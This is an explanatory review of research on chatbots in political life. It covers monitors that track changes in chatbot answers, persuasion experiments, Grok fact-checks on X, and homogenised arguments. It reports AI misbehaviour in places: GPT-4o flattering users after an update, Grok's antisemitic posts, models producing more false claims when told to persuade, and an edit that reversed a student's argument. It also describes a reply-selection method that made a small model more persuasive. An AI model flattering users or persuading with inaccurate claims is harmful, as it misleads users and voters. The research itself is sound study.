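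Most monitors use an API, but *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested the consumer apps. For 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked five configurations of Mistral's, Google's and Anthropic's chatbots to judge 40 actions by recent presidents and 15 possible reforms. Each chatbot answered twice a day in temporary chats, scoring the presidential actions from −5 (very harmful) to +5.

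With Mistral's chatbot excluded, the scores changed less over 25 days than they differed between companies' chatbots. Vasilyev also found three changes in the services that users could easily have missed. On 27 September, the account moved to a new version of Mistral's product, which renamed the incognito mode. On the same day, Mistral's scores became milder, with their average distance from zero falling from 3.20 to 2.50, and its comments became about three times as long. On six other days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data, and its comments were about 16% longer.

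The third change affected both settings of Claude Opus 5. On five days between 15 and 21 September, the model gave neutral judgments more often. The share of presidential actions it scored at zero reached 8% in one setting and 14% in the other, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. The unusual answers stopped on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

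The study compares every day before the release of Opus 5.5 with every day from the release onwards. Comparing the five days that Vasilyev picked for being unusual with the rest would be unfair. The release date is a better dividing line, although Vasilyev may have chosen it only after seeing that the odd answers ended then. The study uses a permutation test, which splits the 30 days at random into groups of the same sizes a million times and counts how often the difference is as large as the real one. Eleven of the 12 measures differed at the 5% level. The test treats the days as interchangeable, but neighbouring days may resemble each other, so the p-values are probably too small. The evidence for Mistral's change is much stronger, because on several measures every day after the switch was outside the earlier range.

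### Two changes that users noticed first

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of the model extravagantly praising bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within about four days. It later explained that the results of its usual tests and a trial with some users had looked good, but that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured excessive agreement.

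Users detected this change faster than most monitors would have. A monitor that tested the model once every two weeks would have had less than a one-in-three chance of testing it during those four days. AI Watchman's method would probably have missed the problem anyway, because a model has little chance to flatter the user when it is asked to repeat Wikipedia pages. A monitor that used a dated API version might have kept testing a model that OpenAI had not changed.

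A daily monitor of ChatGPT itself, with questions from users who held mistaken or partisan views, could have shown how often ChatGPT agreed with such users before the update, how much that rose, and whether the withdrawal brought it back to the earlier level. It could also have shown whether the flattery extended to politics. The posted screenshots are not enough to establish this, because people shared the most striking replies and nobody knows how many ordinary ones they left out.

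Grok's changes were even easier to notice. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts. In July Grok posted antisemitic replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The published edits show that xAI then deleted an instruction about politically incorrect claims. xAI also blamed a faulty update to the software around the model. The Decoder attributes Grok's racist and antisemitic statements to xAI's neglect of safety guidelines and to users who prompted the chatbot to make them.

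These explanations are compatible, and a monitor could have helped show how much each one mattered. If neutral questions about politics had produced extreme answers during the same hours, provocation by users could not have been the whole explanation. The monitor would have needed to post its questions on X, because a change made only to the software on X would not show up through the API. Regular tests over the summer could also have shown whether xAI's prompt edits changed Grok's ordinary answers about taxes or immigration, which people screenshotted far less often.

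Users and journalists number in the millions and are good at noticing shocking or funny behaviour. They are unlikely to notice that Mistral's judgments have become milder or that a chatbot now refuses requests involving two Wikipedia pages. A monitor is most useful for detecting small changes like these, and for measuring how common a behaviour is once users have reported it.

### Costs and ageing questions

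Cen and colleagues report spending $33,482 in total, excluding $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. At full price, less than four months of queries and searches would have cost about $44,800, not including pay for the people who designed the questions and studied the answers. The companies had no say in the research. Anthropic and Perplexity did not grant the credits the team requested, so a permanent monitor can't count on such help.

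AI Watchman is cheaper. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly rounds with DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year in API fees. Repeating every prompt 15 to 25 times, as Metaxa and Engler recommend, would raise that to roughly $170,000–$360,000. Repeating only the prompts for flagged topics would cost far less. Checking 21 topics 20 times, with ten pages per topic, would add 4,200 requests to the 3,121 in an ordinary round and bring the annual bill to about $26,000–$34,000, excluding the baseline repeats.

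Metaxa and Engler also expect some AI companies to take legal action against researchers, as some social media companies have done, and want legislators to protect such research. They argue that companies would benefit from better evidence about their products, though a company whose chatbot has just failed a public test may disagree.

A more basic objection is that fixed questions become outdated. Joe Biden left the presidential race two days before Cen and colleagues' study period began. They kept their questions about him to continue the series and added the same ones about Kamala Harris, but by October few voters were asking how Biden would handle the economy. AI Watchman's pages will also become outdated, and its list of refusal phrases has already needed an almost complete rewrite for GPT-5. A monitor can therefore show no change while the chatbot gives wrong answers about a law passed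 last month.

Changing the questions, however, can change the results even when the chatbot has stayed the same. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem when people switch from one product to another, so they price the old and new products side by side for a time. A monitor could keep about half its questions for years and replace a few of the others each month, asking the old and new ones together for several rounds. For voting information, it could also keep a question's wording and update the correct answer, so that "What is the deadline to register in Michigan?" stays useful from one election to the next.

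## How conversations with chatbots change what people believe

Regular tests can show that a chatbot has started giving a wrong deadline or favouring one party, but to find out whether anyone believed it, researchers must also measure people's beliefs. In the largest experiments so far, thousands of people discussed a candidate or a policy with a language model instructed to change their minds. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude normally have no such instructions, so the results are better evidence of what a campaign could do with a model than of what happens when a voter asks one of these chatbots a question.

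### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a higher minimum wage. She asks each participant how far they agree with the policy, from 0 to 100, and then assigns them at random to one of two groups. One group talks with a chatbot that argues for the policy. The other, the control group, chats about something unrelated. Afterwards she asks everyone the same question again, and a month later she asks a third time to see whether any change has lasted. The effect of the conversation is:

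effect = average final score of the chatbot group − average final score of the control group

If the two groups average 62 and 54, the effect is 8 points. Because the researcher assigned people to groups at random, the groups should be alike on average apart from the conversation, and other influences on opinion, such as that week's news, should affect both. The first score isn't strictly necessary, but including it in the calculation makes the estimate more precise by removing much of the variation between people.

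An effect of 8 points is an average, so it does not mean that 8% of participants changed sides. Everyone might have moved 8 points, or a tenth of them might have moved 80 while the rest stayed where they were.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that randomly assigning people to a type of conversation identifies the effect of the assignment, but not the effect of what the person and the chatbot go on to write. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll could both get a chatbot instructed to be rude, and they would probably have very different conversations with it. If participants who received more arguments changed their minds more, the arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have been curious people who asked for more arguments and were already more open to changing their minds.

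### Candidates, policies and conspiracy theories

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested a model as a campaigner before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and published the results in Nature in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, describes the American experiment. The team asked 2,306 citizens how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. They told the chatbot to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the participant's views.

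In the experiments reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, people who already preferred the candidate the chatbot supported became slightly firmer in their preference, and people who opposed that candidate moved more. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, puts the shift among Americans at nearly four points out of 100 after about six minutes of conversation. The Canadian and Polish experiments showed a similar pattern. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to an online summary of the paper.

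Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments, on policies instead of candidates, to find out what makes a model persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they tested 19 models on 707 political issues with British adults. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, while a summary of the version published in *Science* reports 42,357, presumably because many people took part more than once.

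The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Model size affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive on average. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points despite being thought to be the same size, so the later post-training probably made the difference. A result for "GPT-4o" therefore describes only the version that was tested.

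Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that someone could cheaply make a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download Llama, so safeguards at OpenAI or Google would not stop a campaign or a foreign government from using this method.

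Giving the model personal information about the participant, such as age, party and reasons for holding an opinion, added only 0.4 points on average. This doesn't mean the accommodation described earlier is harmless, because the model here used the information to argue against the participant more effectively, whereas an accommodating chatbot mostly tells the user that she is right.

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in Science that dialogues with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories, although many people assume that believers ignore evidence. The reduction was still present at a follow-up two months later. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. A model's instructions determine whether it tries to weaken a false belief or encourage one.

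### Models against trained humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who had good reason to be persuasive. The work came largely from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Oxford University. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, then exchanged text messages about it with either a human or one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

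| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect against the control group, in points | Lead of the AI models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
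| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the ten proposals themselves, and the best debaters could win £1,000. The coaching tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

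The AI lost its lead only when the team limited it to the debaters' speed and length, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The chat system had also slowed the humans by blocking copy and paste and stopping them from typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaign worker able to use a file of prepared answers might have done better.

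In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. But they were working by text with strangers, and had probably gained most of their experience face to face.

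Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and about two-thirds of those from the first three experiments responded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect that remained is some evidence that participants had not just been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since few would keep that up for so long. The results also show that an effect measured minutes after a conversation can be almost seven times the effect that remains months later.

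### Why dense claims persuade, and why accuracy fell

In the 2025 experiments, the models used one of eight strategies, chosen at random for each conversation. The instruction to provide facts and evidence had the largest effect, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

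When instructed to provide facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across all the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The 2026 experiments found the same relationship for human persuaders, and differences in the number of claims could explain most of why the AI was more persuasive than they were.

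Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why replies with more claims may be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Long, fast replies may also leave people less time to think of objections. The experiments cannot separate these explanations or establish that the number of claims causes the effect, because the team randomly assigned instructions and speed limits but not the number of claims, and the speed limit reduced words, claims and pace together. In a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which makes it more plausible that claims matter.

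Chatbots were often less accurate when they were more persuasive. A model with web search rated every claim in the 2025 experiments, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but this share varied widely. The table shows how four changes affected the models.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
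|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of older (August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply (Llama) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.3, may be chance | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use made-up information (Llama) | −0.7, may be chance | −2.5 |

When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. One plausible explanation is that a model runs out of good facts about a topic such as rail fares when it must produce 25 claims. Conversations with the instruction contained at least 15 accurate claims and nine inaccurate ones, instead of perhaps seven and two, so participants read more than four times as many false claims.

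False claims do not seem to be more persuasive than true ones. David Rand, who worked on both the Nature and the Science papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain also stresses that neither paper claims that inaccurate information persuades better. The last row of the table is often offered as the most direct evidence for this view, but it is a weak test because the instruction to make things up lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

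In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, so false claims may work just as well as true ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with a participant's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Someone using a chatbot to persuade people therefore has little reason to keep it accurate unless a third party checks.

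In all three countries in the Nature study, models arguing for right-wing candidates also made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for candidates on the left or centre, even though all had instructions to stick to facts. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge. Voters could therefore hear more falsehoods from one campaign than from another, even if both used the same model with the same instructions.

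### When nobody has asked the chatbot to persuade

Most people who use chatbots ask for information or advice, and nobody has told the model to persuade them. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for persuasive techniques in simulated conversations of this kind. Models played both the user and the chatbot, using 40 questions from four Reddit forums on politics, mental health, marketing and simple explanations. All but three of the 7,657 replies from the five chatbot models contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of 372 popular human replies to the original posts.

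The figure of almost 100% depends on a very broad definition of persuasion. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of the chatbots' replies and in 82% of those on the forum for simple explanations. Encouragement also counts, so a teacher who explains why the sky is blue and tells a pupil to keep asking questions would have used two persuasive techniques. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five chatbot models, labelled the replies, including some of its own. The two human annotators whose labels served as its standard had agreed with each other only moderately when every technique was given equal weight.

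In their replies, chatbots relied on reasoning, framing and evidence, while people more often used negative emotions and personal experience. Even without being told to persuade, the chatbots replied in a way that resembles the approach that worked best in the persuasion experiments. But Poungpeth and colleagues did not measure anyone's beliefs, and the simulated conversations had no human users whose beliefs could have changed.

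Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that everyday exchanges with chatbots can shift political views, including one by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots that were not instructed to persuade. Ordinary use may also shift views in a different direction from the persuasion experiments. In Timoneda's study, GPT-5.5's answers on abortion moved towards the user's view, so its most likely effect is to make people more confident of what they already think. In the Nature study, chatbots that shared a participant's preference strengthened it only slightly, but that was after a single short conversation.

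### What people learn from chatbots and from search

Experiments on knowledge are closer to ordinary use, because participants look something up instead of listening to an advocate. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 2,858 people for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. One of the team worked at Anthropic, and most of the others worked at the UK AI Security Institute. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, participants used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four political topics. They rated their agreement with true and false statements before and after the research.

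Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with the chatbot as with search. This held for all four topics, even when the chatbot had instructions to be more persuasive. A chatbot can therefore persuade people while they learn from it, at least on these subjects. But people have written a great deal about subjects such as climate change and immigration, and a model that explains them well may still give an outdated registration deadline. Knowledge can also rise on average despite a few serious errors.

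Taylor and Richey had earlier found much the same in the United States. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, they randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help, and asked them about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT and Google users learned similar amounts, and both groups learned more than people without help. ChatGPT users understood what they had read somewhat better.

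BallotBot, a chatbot built for California's November 2024 election, helped voters more than an ordinary digital guide in some respects. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters access to the chatbot, which draws on the state's official voter guide, in the weeks around the election, while others used the digital guide. Voters with BallotBot were better at answering detailed questions about the ballot measures and less overconfident. Less-informed voters also found it easier to get information. Because the researchers had limited BallotBot to official material, the result supports building such tools more than it supports asking a general chatbot.

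### The counterfactual problem

The chatbots in these trials look useful beside no information and unremarkable beside Google. If five points is the gain in knowledge from a chatbot compared with no information, and a search produces the same gain, then someone who switches from search to the chatbot gains:

5 − 5 = 0

Tappin, a London School of Economics researcher who worked on both sets of Hackenburg's experiments, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect always depends on the counterfactual, meaning what the person would otherwise have done. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report either that chatbots make voters better informed or that they make no difference, depending on which alternative it compared them with.

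For a whole population, the relevant counterfactual is a mixture. Suppose an official voter guide raises knowledge by eight points. Of 100 people who start asking a chatbot, 60 would otherwise have used a search engine, 10 would have read the guide and 30 would have looked nothing up. Without the chatbot, their average gain would have been:

0.6 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.8 points

The chatbot therefore adds 1.2 points, not five. If all 30 people who would have looked nothing up had used a search engine instead, the average without the chatbot would have been 5.3 points, and the same chatbot answers would have left people slightly worse informed.

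Tappin reviews evidence that real comparisons vary in this way. Experiments comparing chatbots with expert sources such as the World Health Organization have given mixed results, and in some of them the chatbot left people with less accurate beliefs. Fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 helped people recognise false headlines less than fact-checks by human researchers did. Most of these studies used models that are now obsolete and often lacked web search, so newer chatbots may compare better.

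His clearest example of a poorly chosen comparison is a study of flattery published in Science. People discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those with the flattering chatbot were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. In one of the experiments, however, the other chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Without a chatbot, few people in a quarrel would seek out such a critic, and many would ring a friend, who might flatter them just as much. The study shows that flattery has an effect, but not that people who confide in ChatGPT are worse off than if they had confided in someone else.

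Instead of a chatbot, a campaign might use an email, an advertisement, a canvasser or no contact at all. The 2025 experiments imply that GPT-4o's written message moved people about 7 points and its conversation about 10, so a campaign that replaced the message with the conversation would gain about 3 points. Evidence comparing chatbots with video advertisements is mixed, according to Tappin, and a fair comparison is hard to make. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants watched a human advocate for 30 to 60 seconds, while others could talk with a chatbot for more than eight minutes, so a difference in their effects might come from the extra time. However, a campaign may only get 30 seconds of a voter's attention.

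The problem also affects the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative systems that cause people to take harmful decisions they "would not have otherwise taken". Tappin found no explanation of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. A court could compare the chatbot with no chatbot, a less manipulative version or a human salesman, and its verdict could depend on which it chose.

To find out what chatbots replace, researchers need records of what people did before and what they do now. Browsing data can show that people visit news sites less often, but it doesn't capture conversations with neighbours, and surveys rely on memory. Tappin adds that the alternatives change as chatbots spread, since a friend who would once have been free to talk may be busy with a chatbot.

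### Paid participants and conversations they did not choose

In nearly all these experiments, researchers recruited paid survey-takers and chose what they would discuss. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the participants may still not be typical. People who enjoy debating policy with a stranger may be easier to persuade than those who would never sign up, or they may hold firmer opinions. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over humans was clear in 45 of 49 subgroups, defined by traits such as age and political views, but everyone in those subgroups had volunteered.

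The participants also gave the models far more attention than most voters would. In the 2025 experiments, they had to send at least two messages. After that they could leave without losing their fee, yet the average conversation lasted nine minutes, which suggests that many found it interesting. But they had already set the time aside and had fewer distractions than usual. The experiments measured an effect of 9 points among people who had these conversations, but not how many people would start one, which is needed to estimate the effect across a population.

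Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them might also affect how people respond. Participants in the Nature study knew this, which may have put them on guard. Someone who asks her usual chatbot about a candidate expects help and may be more trusting, though she may also get a balanced reply that isn't meant to persuade her.

Researchers can't assume that a changed opinion leads to a changed vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models talked to people about eight real British petitions and had sizeable effects on their political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this study as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of facts are less effective at getting people to act. Signing a petition and giving away part of £1 are also much easier than changing a vote for president.

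None of these experiments followed people who used their own chatbots for their own questions over several months. A researcher could pay a random half of a group of regular users to stop asking chatbots about politics before an election, then test everyone's knowledge of candidates and registration deadlines. The people who stopped would turn to whatever sources they would have used without chatbots, so the researcher would not have to guess what they would have learned otherwise. The group would have to be very large, because most people ask chatbots about politics so rarely that stopping for a few weeks would change little.

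## How effects on individuals add up in public debate

A conversation that moves one voter by several points may barely move an electorate, because most voters never have that conversation and some have one that pushes them the other way. Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose 40% of voters ask a chatbot about a referendum, 10% of them get an answer that tilts towards yes, and a tilted answer raises their support by 2 points on a 100-point scale. The change in average support among all voters is:

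0.40 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.08 points

If every answer tilts towards yes, the change is ten times as large:

0.40 × 1.00 × 2 = 0.8 points

The 40% figure is high. Pew found in October 2026 that 8% of American adults asked, and if the same share of voters did, the two results would fall to 0.016 and 0.16 points. The calculation also assumes that the shift lasts until polling day, but most of the effect in the persuasion experiments faded within months.

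Even 0.8 points could decide a close vote. Suppose voters are spread evenly along the scale, with 1% of them in each one-point band, and everyone above 50 votes yes. A tilted answer would switch anyone in the two bands just below 50 from no to yes. If 40% of the voters in those bands got a tilted answer, yes would gain 0.8% of the vote, or 8,000 votes in a million, compared with 800 in the first example.

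Accommodation can change public opinion without moving the average. Suppose support averages 30 in one half of the electorate and 70 in the other, and chatbots that agree with their users push each group 2 points outwards, to 28 and 72. The overall average stays at 50, but the gap between the groups grows from 40 points to 44. If only 40% of each group used such a chatbot, the gap would grow to 41.6. Pollsters who tracked only average support would miss the change in both cases.

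These sums leave out people who never use a chatbot but read what others write with one, or whose local newspaper loses readers to AI summaries. These indirect effects could be larger or smaller than the effects on users, and researchers have to measure them separately.

### Fact-checking in public threads

On X, anyone can tag xAI's Grok in a reply to a post, and Grok answers in the thread, where others can read it. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language posts asking Grok or a rival bot, Perplexity, for fact-checks between February and September 2025. In their survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. This is a real benefit, though it was measured in a survey rather than among people scrolling through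 X. When the researchers named the bot, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's.

The bots were fairly unreliable. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through the API did better than the bot on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes inaccurate and conflicting answers during the fighting that June, when people had few settled facts to check them against.

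Most of Grok's replies on X reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from the bot's first months on the platform. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. A few replies may have had huge audiences, but the typical one probably mattered mainly to the person who asked. About 77% of users appeared only once in the sample, although it will have missed some of their other requests.

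Grok's main advantage over Community Notes is speed. Community Notes are corrections by X users, which X displays only if raters with different rating histories find them helpful. Grok usually replied within three minutes, whereas the first helpful note typically appeared 21 hours after the original post. For 86% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, someone had asked Grok first.

Grok can also confirm that a post is true, whereas X displays Community Notes only if they call a post misleading. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Of the posts Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51% true. X displayed notes on only 3.3% of all the questioned posts. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming questioned posts, but X's rules barred it from displaying them.

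People who wrongly doubt accurate information may therefore get help from Grok that they would not find elsewhere on X. But the 51% figure relies on Grok's own verdicts. Perplexity's model agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts it could check and 80% of the "false" ones, but two models can make the same mistake. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so users often had little to check.

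Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou projected how activity on Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. This is a correlation, and the projection, based on the previous three months, cannot account for other changes at X. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok requests were no more or less likely to get a helpful note, but they studied only posts on which someone had asked Grok, so they could not compare them with posts on which nobody had. Both findings could be true if volunteers lost interest in the whole programme instead of avoiding particular posts.

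Correcting one false belief does not necessarily make people better at spotting the next. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real images presented in a misleading context. Some discussed the images with a chatbot that asked guiding questions, while others got links, a written explanation or no help. The chatbot produced the largest immediate improvement in telling true from false, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later, when participants had no help, the chatbot group had no advantage. In India, the chatbot group's performance declined relative to the control group, even on claims the chatbot never discussed.

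### Whether chatbots make arguments more alike

A person who asks a chatbot to draft an opinion piece may publish an argument that thousands of others also receive. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the questions from 195 debates in the New York Times and 61 forums in Boston Review, and compared the models' essays with those of the original contributors. An argument counted as unique if no other essay in the same group made substantially the same one.

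| Measure | Human writers | Models given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments among New York Times essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Strong stance on two-sided New York Times questions | 76.1% | 63.4% |

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without excess, but only two of the nine human writers did. Others wrote about religious purification rituals or traced the obsession to 19th-century social factors.

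The contrast probably overstates the danger to public debate. Editors had invited the human contributors, presumably in part because they disagreed, and nine randomly chosen readers might have repeated one another more. The team also compared main arguments using one representative answer per model, which leaves out each model's less usual answers. When the team asked for varied essays, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, though a typical model still covered only about half of the human arguments. Nobody in the study used a model to express their own opinion, so the study supports a plausible mechanism but does not measure a change in public debate.

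Experiments with human writers come closer. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites one by Padmakumar and He, in which people who wrote argumentative essays with a model produced less varied essays as a group. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, giving a random 55 access to GPT-4o-mini. They report that heavy use led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral. But participants chose how much to use the model, and only about half of the 55 used it heavily. People with no firm view may have been the most willing to let a model write for them. Comparing all 55 with the 45 who had no access would avoid this problem.

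The team also had three models edit 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The models changed the essays more, and in a more uniform direction, than the students did when revising their own work. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, reversed the comparison and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The study measured effects on the text, and a careful writer could have rejected this edit.

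There is less evidence about what people publish. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that greater use of language models coincided with less variation in the complexity of people's writing. But in news articles, AI use did not predict the change, perhaps because editors limited it. Writing complexity is also a poor measure of the variety of opinions, since two columnists can disagree about immigration in equally simple sentences. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models mathematically how writers who share an assistant could drift towards one style, and how personalisation might prevent it. The model is not supported by field data.

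If arguments do become more alike, officials could find public consultations harder to interpret. An official who receives a thousand similar letters objecting to a new road may not know whether the writers came up with the same reason independently or got it from the same chatbot.

### Visits to news sites

Readers who get their answer from an AI summary may never open the article it came from, and the publisher then loses a visit and the advertising revenue from it. *LLM Civic Discourse* cites research by Pew in which people clicked through to websites about half as often when Google showed an AI summary. This is a correlation, though the primer treats the summary as the cause. Google does not show summaries at random. A search for the date of an election may be more likely to produce a summary than a search for a newspaper's home page, and it would probably lead to fewer clicks even without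 a summary.

The total loss also depends on how many searches produce a summary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that summaries appear on 40% of the searches that would otherwise send readers to news sites, and really do halve the clicks on those searches. News sites would then lose 20% of their visits from Google. A newspaper that gets a third of its visits from Google would lose about 7% of its total, while one that relies on subscribers who open its app would lose very few.

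Fewer visits to news sites could plausibly lead to worse public debate. A local paper with less revenue might stop sending a reporter to council meetings, and then neither voters nor chatbots would have a reliable account of them. *LLM Civic Discourse* also mentions some evidence that language models direct attention to large international news sites instead of smaller local ones. But newspapers were losing readers and advertisers long before chatbots, so if a paper closed after Google introduced summaries, the timing alone would not show that the summaries caused it.

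### Reddit's largest political forum

The most direct evidence about a whole forum comes from r/politics, Reddit's largest forum for political news and discussion. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier:

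effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

The subtraction removes any change that happens every winter. The team measured political slant on a scale from −1 to +1 by comparing the words in each comment with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counted as liberal and "illegal immigrants" as conservative.

After the release, comments by liberal-leaning users moved left by about 0.003, and those by conservative-leaning users moved right by about the same amount. Toxicity, which a separate model scored from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.002 from an overall average of 0.173, or roughly 1%. Wang and colleagues call the change in slant substantial because it would move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. But most comments had very similar scores, so a tiny shift can move a comment past many others.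 A regular reader would probably not have noticed either change.

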